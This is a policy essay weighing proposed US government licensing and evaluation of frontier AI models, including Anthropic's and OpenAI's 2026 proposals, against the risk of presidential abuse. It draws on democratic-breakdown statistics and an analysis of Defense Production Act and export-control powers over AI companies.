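A statute outlasts an executive order because no president can repeal it alone. Forethought describes laws as hard to establish but hard to remove afterwards, and company policies as easier both to establish and to remove. A statute may be necessary in any case. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts require an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could run an approval system.

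A statute also slows down smaller changes. Khan (2026), in a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that an agency cannot rewrite binding rules at will. The Administrative Procedure Act requires it to give notice, take public comments and offer a reasoned basis for each change. A new president who wanted "safety" to include agreement with government policy would have to argue for this in public and then defend it in court. But AI develops faster than an agency can change rules this way, a mismatch that worries Mark and Scher. Letting the agency act faster would reduce the mismatch but restore some of the discretion the statute was supposed to remove.

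A more serious problem is that a statute preserves the power as well as the limits on it. The next president inherits a licensing office that already has staff and a budget, and ignoring a limit on that office is much easier than building it would have been.

The case for central controls with written limits is therefore strongest when officials cannot use the power without respecting the limit. An agency that must win a lawsuit before it can block a model cannot abuse that power until a judge agrees. But a licensing office with a legal duty to be fair can refuse a license before any court reviews the decision, and the duty matters only if the company sues and survives long enough to win.

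### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In June 2026 the heads of two leading AI developers proposed versions of this position to the US government. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should have to pass safety tests, as aircraft do. He had previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices. He now wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

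Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and cites the East India Company as a firm that took on the powers of a state. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI as capable as the government's own. But he does not ask Congress to narrow the export law that the Commerce Department used against his company two days later.

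A framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay shows how the limits might work. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An independent evaluator would examine each developer's models and publish an assessment. The government agency could then act on any of four violations:

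- The developer did not complete or publish the required reports.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could not act on its own opinion of the risk. It might also have to sue for any remedy except temporary orders against imminent dangers, and those orders would lapse unless a court upheld them. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could get fast court review.

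These are serious limits, but Anthropic offers them as options that lawmakers can "mix and match" with the penalties, so Congress could adopt the blocking power and drop the lawsuit requirement. The list of violations also leaves room for abuse, because two of the four depend on judgments about the evaluator, and the agency might license and rate evaluators. A hostile president could have the agency declare a rival's evaluator unqualified, even if the president couldn't call the rival's model dangerous.

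OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would not let the government block a model's release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty, so an official could not use such a delay to stop a release.

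The government would still have some leverage under this plan. CAISI's director would report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior Cabinet-level official, and the Commerce Department sends the letters that impose export licences. A harsh evaluation could give grounds for such a letter. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized evaluation, so a company that CAISI neglected might lose its government customers.

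Khan, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, worries instead that the evaluator would be too weak. Developers could release models on schedule whenever the evaluator fell behind. The paper never defines "severe risk", and there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers it names, including loss of control. Since OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety, Khan warns that Congress could end working state rules years before the federal evaluations were ready.

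Both companies stand to gain a great deal. OpenAI would keep the final decision on every release and avoid separate state laws. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, so equal treatment would protect it directly. Amodei also promised substantial money to promote the proposal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared this kind of regulation to drug companies designing an approval process too costly for generic drug makers.

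The size thresholds answer part of that charge because they exempt small companies. They don't help a company that is about to cross them, or a large competitor that publishes its weights. A regulator may demand more proof from that competitor before a release, since the release can't be reversed. But Anthropic would also be giving the government the power to block Anthropic's own main products, which would be odd if its only aim were profit. The companies' motives justify reading the details closely, but they don't justify dismissing the arguments, most of which people outside the industry made first.

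### When the president ignores the limits

The main objection is still that a president willing to abuse the controls will also ignore the limits on them, so the limits restrain only presidents who did not want to abuse the controls.

Forethought accepts that a leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives reasons to expect that safeguards would still help somewhat. A government can't rewrite its contracts with AI suppliers on its own, and removing some safeguards would hurt other powerful people, who might resist. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would take power if they had an easy chance but wouldn't spend years preparing to do it.

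A theory of coups that Davidson described to AXRP suggests a further reason to write in clear limits. The theory, from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, is that a military coup succeeds when each officer expects the others to go along with it. If this also holds for officials and company lawyers, a clear legal limit could help them resist even when no court enforces it. When an order plainly breaks the law, everyone can see that others may refuse too, which is harder to judge when the order rests on a vague power. This works only while the government still needs people to carry out its orders.

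Written limits protect much better against favouritism and petty revenge than against someone trying to end democracy, so their overall effect depends on who does the damage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three in four hostile presidents are opportunists, and that limits prevent 60% of the damage opportunists would do but only 10% of what determined presidents would do. If both kinds would do equal damage, the limits prevent nearly half of the total. If a determined president would do ten times as much damage as an opportunist, they prevent only about 22%.

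For the case for limited controls to survive the objection, several things would have to be true:

- The controls reduce a danger that secure software, disease defences and liability law would leave in place.
- The statute closes off the older and looser powers, or a president could already do so much with those powers that the new one adds little.
- The power cannot operate until someone outside the president's control agrees, and that person can decide within days.
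- The evaluators have enough staff to meet their deadlines. A rule that silence means permission protects companies from a hostile president, but it also lets a dangerous model through when the office is overwhelmed.
- Determined presidents are rare enough, or the extra damage that the controls would let them do is small enough, that the danger from AI itself outweighs what the limits fail to stop.

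## How often wealthy, established democracies break down

Most estimates by political scientists suggest that democracies like the United States very rarely end. But most critics of AI controls describe abuses that happen far more often.

A democracy breaks down when voters can no longer remove the people in power. Backsliding is a decline in checks on the executive or in the fairness of elections, and a country can backslide for years and then recover. An elected government can also commit a single abuse, such as ordering a tax audit of a critic, while courts and elections still work. A single abuse is enough to justify concern about centralized AI controls, because a company denied a licence for political reasons is harmed even if the president loses the next election and leaves on time. Breakdown matters because it may leave no one able to undo the harm.

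### Single abuses are common

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, keeps a list of specific threats on the forecasting website Metaculus, with written criteria for deciding whether each has happened. According to the group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), eleven of the 37 events on the list for 2025–2026 had happened by August.

Some of these look a lot like the abuses that critics of AI controls fear. The White House directed federal agencies to target prominent critics of the president. The Department of Homeland Security gave the prison company GEO Group a contract worth over $100 million without competition, after the company had donated $1 million to a political fund linked to President Trump. (The criteria did not require proof that the donation bought the contract.)

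Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that the White House will again direct agencies against at least three prominent critics in 2027–2028, and three AI forecasting systems gave between 70% and 88%. The Metaculus forecasters also gave a 45% chance that the president or another official will tell federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order. The AI systems and Bright Line Watch's experts put that chance at 11–24%, which is still a substantial risk for anyone relying on courts to limit an AI control.

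These forecasts cover two years of one presidency, and later presidents may behave better. But a licensing office could last through five or ten presidential terms, and it seems very likely that someone in that time would try to use it for ordinary political ends. For single abuses, then, *p* (the chance that a hostile executive comes to hold the control) is high, so the argument has to be about how much extra damage the control allows.

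### The reassuring estimates

In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. They excluded major fuel exporters, where wealth doesn't seem to protect democracy in the same way. The pattern held for about another twenty years, until Turkey stopped meeting the minimum standards for an electoral democracy sometime between 2016 and 2018. Turkey's income per person was then 70% higher than Argentina's had been in 1975, after adjusting for prices.

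Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, concluded that Turkey was an exception rather than a warning. They studied 5,563 country-years (one country observed for one year) between 1920 and 2019, and estimated how the risk of breakdown changes with income, excluding oil revenue. A typical democracy with an income of $5,000 per person had a 60% chance of surviving for 20 years. At $20,000 the chance was 97%, equivalent to a breakdown risk of about 0.15% a year.

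They also found that 22 of the 30 countries that backslid noticeably between 2000 and 2019 remained democracies. An earlier working paper that went back to 1900 had found that more than two-thirds of backsliding democracies eventually broke down. The longer period includes the 1920s and 1930s and gives slow declines more time to end in breakdown. Some of the 22 countries may still break down.

In a 2018 *Washington Post* article, now on the political science website Good Authority, Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated that the annual risk of democratic breakdown in the United States in 2016 was less than 1 in 3,000. He based the estimate on how often democracies with a given income, growth rate, political history and set of neighbours have become dictatorships. His model uses Polity, a dataset that scores countries from −10 to +10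 and classes those scoring 6 or more as democracies.

By the same model, the risk in Germany in 1932 was 78 times higher. That is still under 3% (78 times 1 in 3,000), yet Hitler took power the following January. The model does not account for who is in office or what they intend. It can rank countries by underlying risk, but it will give a low probability of breakdown even to a democracy that is about to fall.

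Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, repeated the exercise with several datasets. The yearly risk for a country like the United States came out very differently in each:

| Dataset | What counts as failure | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | No longer "free" | 1 in 170 |
| V-Dem | No longer a democracy | 1 in 1,400 |
| Polity | Score falls below 6 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Lexical Index | No longer an electoral democracy | 1 in 5 million |

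The Freedom House figure is high partly because a country can fall from "free" to "partly free" without becoming a dictatorship. Even so, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 30,000. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously but thinks they all indicate a very low risk. The final version of the paper, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), keeps that conclusion.

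This kind of model has had some success. A simpler version, which used only income and state strength and no data after 1999, predicted 22 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 by Polity's definition, and 22 happened. By V-Dem's definition, it predicted 19, and 40 happened.

In 2020 Polity's coders decided that the United States was no longer a democracy. Treisman thinks they departed from their own criteria, and he may well be right. But if coders can make a mistake that large about a country as closely watched as the United States, their data are weak evidence about a risk as small as 1 in 2,500.

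The most extreme estimate comes from *"American Exceptionalism" and the 2020 Election* (Przeworski, 2020). The party holding the US presidency had lost it 22 times since 1800, and each time the winner took office peacefully. From this record, Przeworski calculated the chance of breakdown at 1 in 1.6 million elections, or once in 6.4 million years with an election every four years. Przeworski argues that the losing party accepts defeat because fighting would harm the party and it can hope to win next time. Winners hold back for a similar reason, and with repetition this becomes a habit.

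Przeworski plainly did not rely on the odds of 1 in 1.6 million. In the same essay he describes a deeply hostile electorate and a president with a great deal to lose personally, and calls the atmosphere "ominously familiar" from his years in Latin America. He still expected Trump to leave peacefully. Seven weeks later a mob attacked the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result. The winner took office, so democracy did not break down, but it came close enough to make those odds hard to believe.

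### Whether Hungary breaks the income threshold

In the 2018 article, Treisman wrote that no democracy had ever failed with an income above $22,000 per person. But by the definitions of Freedom House and V-Dem, Hungarian democracy failed in 2018 at an income of about $26,000, after the governing party had taken over many formally independent institutions. Under the Polity dataset, the richest democracy to fail is still Malaysia in 2014, at $22,000. Under the Lexical Index, it is Turkey in 2018, at $19,000.

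Treisman therefore put the ceiling at about $26,000 in 2021. American income was $55,000 in 2018, so Hungary doesn't show that a democracy as rich as the United States can break down. But the ceiling is only the highest income at which a democracy has broken down so far, and a breakdown in a richer country would raise it, as Hungary's did. Few countries had incomes above $26,000 until recent decades, so the record for democracies in that range is short.

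### What 1,076 years without a breakdown can show

Skeptonomics' blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* works out how confident we can be that an old democracy is safe, given that so few have failed. In the dataset it uses, democracies over 50 years old had no breakdowns in 1,076 country-years.

The most obvious estimate of the risk is zero, but nobody believes that breakdown is impossible. A standard way to find the highest plausible risk is to ask what yearly rate *r* would produce such a clean record only 2.5% of the time:

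(1 − *r*)<sup>1076</sup> = 0.025

The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for how often wealthy, established democracies break down is about 0.34% a year. The true rate could be far lower, but this record alone is not enough to establish that.

The post uses the rule of succession to get a single best guess. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule estimates the chance of it happening next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here that is 1/1,078, or about 0.09%. One breakdown in the same number of years would double the estimate, and other datasets contain such cases. In Polity, Greek democracy failed in 1915 after 52 years, and in the Lexical Index, Venezuelan democracy failed in 2008 after 51.

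Both calculations overstate the evidence by treating every country-year as a separate test. The same president usually governs for at least four years, and a financial crisis can hit dozens of countries at once. With fewer independent tests, the estimates are more uncertain. At the other extreme, counting each of the 25 old democracies as a single test would give 1/27, or 3.7% a year.

Skeptonomics rejects both extremes and settles on a yearly risk of 0.2% to 1%, which corresponds to between 500 and 100 independent tests, but admits to having no good way to choose within that range. The rule of succession is also rather pessimistic, because it starts by assuming that a 90% yearly risk is as likely as a 1% risk. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, would roughly halve these figures.

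As with the earlier calculation for presidential terms, the chance of at least one breakdown in 20 years is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>20</sup>:

| Yearly risk | Where it comes from | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | Treisman's 2018 article | 0.7% |
| 0.2% | Low end of the range in Skeptonomics | 3.9% |
| 0.34% | Top of the 95% interval | 6.6% |
| 1% | High end of the range in Skeptonomics | 18% |

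The 5% risk per presidential term in the earlier illustration is about 1.3% a year, slightly above the highest rate in this table, so it is on the high side as an estimate of democratic breakdown. The chance of a president who would misuse a licensing office to punish a critic is surely higher than 5% per term.

### Backsliding in the United States

The long record of old democracies may also be a poor guide to their future because the main threat has changed. Soldiers overthrew many democracies in the twentieth century, but more recently elected leaders have usually done the damage.

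Rau and Stokes (2024) studied this newer danger in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*. They counted a democracy as eroding when its own leader's actions made the government less accountable both to voters and civil society and to courts and legislatures. They found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, lasting nine years on average.

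Income inequality was the most reliable predictor of democratic erosion. A country as equal as Sweden had a 4% chance of being in a period of erosion in any given year, one as unequal as the United States had 8.4%, and South Africa had 31%. Because these periods last years, the chance of a new one beginning in any given year is much lower. Dividing 8.4% by a period length of nine years gives very roughly 1% for a country like the United States.

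Rau and Stokes found no sign that older democracies were safer from backsliding, even when they left out the United States, and national wealth gave only weak protection. This undercuts the main reasons for confidence that American democracy will resist backsliding, but it doesn't refute the estimates of breakdown. Treisman found that higher income generally went with a lower risk of both coups and takeovers by elected leaders. Wealth may do little to stop a leader from weakening democracy but a good deal to stop that leader from ending it. With only 23 cases of erosion to study, nobody can be very sure.

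The United States is now backsliding by several measures. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks thousands of experts to rate hundreds of features of each country's politics. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for over 50 years. V-Dem's score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century. Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit also lowered their ratings of the United States, according to the Pew Research Center (2026).

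V-Dem still classes the United States as an electoral democracy, as American Values' *US Democracy Is Backsliding, 3 Separate Reports Say* explains, and the country's election scores were stable. By V-Dem's measure, American democracy has backslid but not broken down. The backsliding should still lower our confidence in the reassuring models, because Treisman had also estimated the risk that the country would lose its status as a liberal democracy and found it extremely low in recent years.

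In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average was 60, up from a low of 53 in April 2025. The experts had recently given Canada 88 and Mexico 60. They also chose the description that best fits the country now, and estimated how likely each one is to fit in 2032:

| Description | Share choosing it for 2026 | Average probability for 2032 |
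|---|---|---|
| Fair elections, strong checks on power | 3% | 24% |
| Fair elections, moderate checks | 55% | 41% |
| Unfair elections, weak checks | 41% | 27% |
| Voters can't remove leaders, no real checks | 1% | 8% |

The last row's 8% chance of breakdown within about six years is roughly 1.4% a year, about forty times Treisman's estimate for 2016. Nine in ten of the experts also considered *Trump v. Slaughter* a threat to democracy. In that 2026 decision, the Supreme Court struck down protections against presidents dismissing the heads of independent agencies. An agency that licensed AI models might well need that kind of protection.

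### The test in November 2026

Bright Line Watch had not published another expert survey by early December, but the midterm elections provided new evidence. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Sides and Lee (2026), *What the midterm showed about American democracy*, reviews the results. Frances Lee, a political scientist, had predicted a normal midterm. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in over a century. Trump accepted the results, and losing candidates were conceding, although some very close races were still undecided.

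Attempts to tilt the elections did not work very well either. Republicans in North Carolina had redrawn the state's districts to win 11 of its 14 seats in the House of Representatives. When Lee spoke, Democrats looked likely to win 10 of them. Republicans had apparently spread their voters too thinly, so a large swing cost them seats they had considered safe.

These results are strong evidence that voters can still remove the people in power. They also count against the view of the 41% of experts who had called American elections unfair, though a party with a large enough lead can win an unfair election. They are weaker evidence about what a president can do between elections. In *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, McFaul (2026) predicts that any further attempt by Trump to undermine democratic institutions over the next two years will fail. That is too confident, since an official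 can send a company an export-control letter without a vote in Congress. In *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America's Democracy*, Okafor (2026) argues that democracy "still remains in the red" despite the Democratic victory.

### Whether the experts are too gloomy

Most measures of backsliding depend on expert judgement, and experts may be influenced by alarming news or by each other. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked for signs of global decline that don't depend on anyone's opinion. They found that leaders worldwide were losing elections about as often as before, were not winning by larger margins, and were no better at evading term limits.

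Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, suggests why experts might overestimate the danger. People judge vivid events, such as coups, to be more likely than they are. They also tend to assume that a warning sign makes a disaster likely because it often preceded past disasters. For example, many civil wars follow political polarization, but most polarized countries never have one. Treisman offers these as plausible guesses and presents no evidence that they explain what experts believe.

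The evidence of bias in forecasts is better. Bright Line Watch has found that its experts tend to expect more bad events than happen, and it now adjusts some of their predictions. The 8% estimate for breakdown by 2032 has not been adjusted, so it is probably too high.

Rau and Stokes reply that other researchers have defended expert ratings, and that even Little and Meng consider V-Dem's the best available. Counts of lost elections and broken term limits would miss most of the abuses that matter for AI controls, such as a government quietly delaying a critic's licence. For single abuses, the list on Metaculus is more useful than expert ratings or counts because it covers whether particular things happened. It still requires some judgement, and Metaculus has had to cancel questions whose criteria turned out to be faulty.

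### A break-even comparison

None of these estimates can settle whether to build a control, because its benefits matter too. A control is worth building if

*a* × *C* > *p* × *h*,

where *a* is the amount by which it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, *C* is the cost of that catastrophe, *p* is the chance of a hostile holder, and *h* is the extra harm that the control lets such a holder do. The extra harm is what remains after any legal or technical limits have done their work, so *h* equals *d* × *f* in the earlier formula. It also has to include any increase in the chance of breakdown that the control itself causes.

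The right-hand side needs separate parts for a single abuse and a breakdown, because a breakdown is much less likely but does far more damage. The inputs below cover 20 years and are illustrative assumptions, except for the chances of breakdown, which are the estimates above rounded to 4% and 18%. The catastrophe costs $10 trillion in both cases.

| | Assumptions that favour the control | Assumptions that oppose it |
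|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | 1 percentage point | 0.2 percentage points |
| **Expected benefit** | **$100 billion** | **$20 billion** |
| Single abuses: chance × extra harm | 50% × $10 billion = $5 billion | 90% × $50 billion = $45 billion |
| Breakdown: chance × extra harm | 4% × $500 billion = $20 billion | 18% × $2 trillion = $360 billion |
| **Expected harm** | **$25 billion** | **$405 billion** |

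The control's benefit is four times its harm under the favourable assumptions, but under the unfavourable ones its harm is about twenty times its benefit. In the unfavourable case, the catastrophe would have to cost about $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, for the benefit to equal the harm. A disaster on Bostrom's scale could cost that much, but a permanent dictatorship might also do far more than $2 trillion of harm.

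Swapping the two chances of breakdown does not reverse either result. The favourable case still has a small net benefit at an 18% chance, with $100 billion of benefit and $95 billion of harm. In the unfavourable case, harm still exceeds benefit at a 4% chance, by $125 billion to $20 billion. This holds even at Treisman's 0.7%, because the harm from single abuses alone is greater than the control's benefit.

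So two people could agree about the future of American democracy and still disagree about AI controls. With these inputs, the decision depends more on how much the controls would reduce the danger from AI and how much they would add to what a president can already do.

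## What a US president can already do to an AI company

A US president can already make an AI company answer questions under oath, serve the government before its other customers and stop serving foreigners. Congress wrote the statutes behind these powers for other purposes, such as tank production and weapons exports, so lawyers disagree about how far the statutes apply to AI. The more the statutes allow, the less a new control would add to the damage a hostile president could do.

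The broadest relevant law is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Three of its seven original titles survive. Title I lets the president give orders to companies, and Title VII includes a power to demand information. Title III lets the government lend to companies or buy from them to expand production. A president could use it to reward a friendly company, but it provides no way to stop an unfriendly one. Federal agencies made 222 Title III investments worth about $3.2 billion in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025).

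The president can use these powers only for "national defense", which the Act defines to include energy, homeland security and space. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have made the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Most of the powers lapse unless Congress renews them every few years, and the latest renewal runs until September 30, 2026.

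### Demanding information

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president require any person to keep records, file reports, testify under oath or admit inspectors. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, also covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Before an inquiry, officials must define its purpose and check that no reliable agency already has the data.

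Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a year in prison or a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a large company, but a court can also order the company to comply with a subpoena and punish it for contempt if it doesn't. A company can ask the government to keep its answers confidential, but the president can publish them after deciding that secrecy would harm national defence.

In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, considers section 705 clear and strong. He thinks officials could use it to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs, but he expects legal challenges if they apply it to companies outside the traditional defence industry.

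President Biden used section 705 to collect information about AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing the most capable models. In September it proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have made the reports quarterly. Each developer would have reported:

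- training it had carried out that quarter or planned for the next six months;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of safety tests, including whether the model could help make biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself.

Owners of the largest computing clusters would have reported each cluster's location and computing power. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to keep reporting until it had filed seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them.

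The Bureau justified all this on defence grounds. It said arms manufacturers would need to build AI into their products, so the government had to know which models existed and how reliable they were. The Bureau thereby began a compute register without new legislation.

The Bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's order the same day. This case of political inheritance is reassuring because the new president gave up a system for monitoring AI companies. But revoking the order left section 705 in place for the next president, and that section doesn't require the government to destroy the answers it has already collected.

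Biden's order also left a legal precedent. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that this precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all. Thirteen months after the order's repeal, Trump's defence secretary threatened Anthropic, probably with Title I, which is far more coercive than a survey. This looks like a mild example of Justice Jackson's worry that precedents outlive the orders behind them, though the threat might well have come without the precedent.

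The survey also weakens one premise of the loaded-weapon argument, that a hostile president would need years to build controls from scratch. Commerce sent it 88 days after Biden's order, so a president could have a basic list of leading developers within months. But the survey went only to companies that officials already knew about, and relied on them to answer honestly. Inspectors who checked a register against chip sales would find other companies, but such a register would take much longer to build.

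### Priority access to a model

Under Title I, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can require companies to accept defence contracts and perform them before all others. An allocation power also lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions, when this seems to help national defence.

Priority access is the easiest demand to justify. The Defense Department places about 300,000 priority orders a year, by Baker's count, and Rozenshtein regards the authority as well established. An AI developer that received one would have to put the government's work first. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it would normally have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order, but after a disaster officials can demand an answer in as little as six hours. The developer would also have to pass the priority on to the suppliers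 it needs to fill the order, which could include its cloud provider.

The developer can't charge the government more than it charges comparable customers, or impose different terms. Priority orders give the president early use of a model but not much power to hurt the company, though a very large order could crowd out other customers when computing power is scarce. The regulations forbid priority orders for more than the buyer needs, but in practice the government would judge its own needs.

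### Removing the limits in a contract

A president might order an AI company to supply its model without the contract terms that forbid the government to use it for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted something close to this from Anthropic in February 2026. Whether Title I of the Defense Production Act allows such an order depends mainly on whether the unrestricted model is the same product as the restricted one.

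The government can argue that a model without the company's restrictions is the same product the company already sells, because the weights and capabilities don't change. It can add that the Defense Production Act's allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. The company can answer that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone.

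The company's best support is 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c) (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). It lets a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the company doesn't supply what is being ordered. Both exceptions seem to apply. But the rule starts with "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce", and the Commerce Secretary works for the president, so the rule protects a company much better against a procurement officer than against the White House. If Commerce directed the company to accept the order, the company would have to argue that the statute itself doesn't allow it.

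Baker finds the statute ambiguous. It requires "performance under contracts", which suggests existing contracts, but also "acceptance", which suggests new ones. He reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security seem to read it as requiring a company to accept orders even for things it doesn't ordinarily make. FEMA's guidance for contractors is narrower and requires acceptance only if the business normally sells the item. Baker thinks that if Congress wanted to force companies to make new products, the law ought to state this clearly.

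The major questions doctrine also helps the company, because the statute's wording is unclear. The government answers that Congress obviously meant this Act to authorize some compulsion. Rozenshtein agrees with the legal researcher Charlie Bullock that neither side is certain to win, but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. A developer would have a stronger case if it held every customer to the same limits, because it could hardly argue that it doesn't supply an unrestricted version after selling one to an agency.

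The allocation power is more dangerous to a company than a priority order, because a president could try to use it to assign a cloud provider's computing capacity to defence work and leave a disfavoured developer with none. Nobody knows whether this would be lawful. Baker wrote in 2021 that the executive branch appeared not to have used the power since the Korean War, except to designate civilian aircraft for military use in an emergency. Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic as a more recent use.

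One restriction might stop such an order. The president cannot use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence. The president must also find that the defence need can't otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in that market. Presidents Trump and Biden both made these findings for medical supplies. The restriction mentions only "material", whereas the allocation power also covers services and facilities, so a court would have to decide whether the restriction protects customers of a cloud service. It also might not apply if the president took capacity from only one company.

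A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would narrow Title I. The bill would let the president use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This would prevent routine misuse, but a determined president could declare a national emergency first.

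### Forced retraining

The president might instead order a developer to retrain its model so that it no longer refuses certain requests. Retraining looks much more like making a new product than supplying the existing model under a new contract does. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein doubts this would be enough, given the major questions doctrine.

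The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple's help, because the government was asking for a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that fills gaps in the courts' authority. The Defense Production Act (DPA) expressly grants a power to compel, so the government would have a stronger case against an AI developer than it had against Apple.

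Forced retraining also raises a First Amendment question that no court has settled. If a developer's decisions about what its model will and won't do are editorial choices, like a newspaper's, then forcing it to retrain the model would compel it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far this extends. The government could reply that a model built for military use is equipment, and that the military may set the specifications for what it uses.

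The president would also need the company's engineers. Title I excludes contracts of employment, so an order could bind the company but could not stop its staff from resigning.

Because disobeying any of these orders is a crime, a company that received one would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend it. Judges can sometimes do this within days. But the Act also makes complying less risky, because a company that obeys is not liable for breaking its other contracts, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Baker observes that having a power is sometimes enough to get results without using it. Legal uncertainty favors the president, since a company that misjudges the law risks prosecution, while an official who does so usually risks only losing the case.

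### Stopping access through export law

Title I is designed to make companies supply things. A president who wants to stop a model has a better tool in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of technology with military uses. The department normally does this by publishing rules, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and in secret.

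Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June 2026 order against Anthropic unprecedented. The order applied to every foreign national and to models that no export rule had restricted.

Export control law most clearly covers a model's weights. Sending them abroad is an export. Giving a foreign engineer access to them inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country, unless the engineer is a permanent resident. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign staff.

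The export rules might also cover a model's answers. They apply to information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool could qualify. This would justify blocking that kind of answer. As Rozenshtein explains, to justify banning all foreign access, the government would also have to claim that the company's own filters don't work.

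The hardest question is whether a foreigner who only uses a model remotely has received an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that counting this as an export would stretch the rules considerably. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a user who types a question sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

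Commerce could respond that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this with recovering the source code that programmers wrote from object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, slowly and with difficulty, but the rules don't treat sharing object code as a deemed export. There seems to be little reason to treat distillation differently. In January 2026, the House of Representatives also passed a bill to extend the law to remote use, which suggests it doubted that the law already covered such use.

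The Trump administration caused some of the difficulty itself. In May 2025 it rescinded a Biden-era rule that had put the weights of advanced models on the list of controlled items. The repeal didn't stop officials from acting to restrict Anthropic's models a year later, but it left them with a weaker legal basis. They cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

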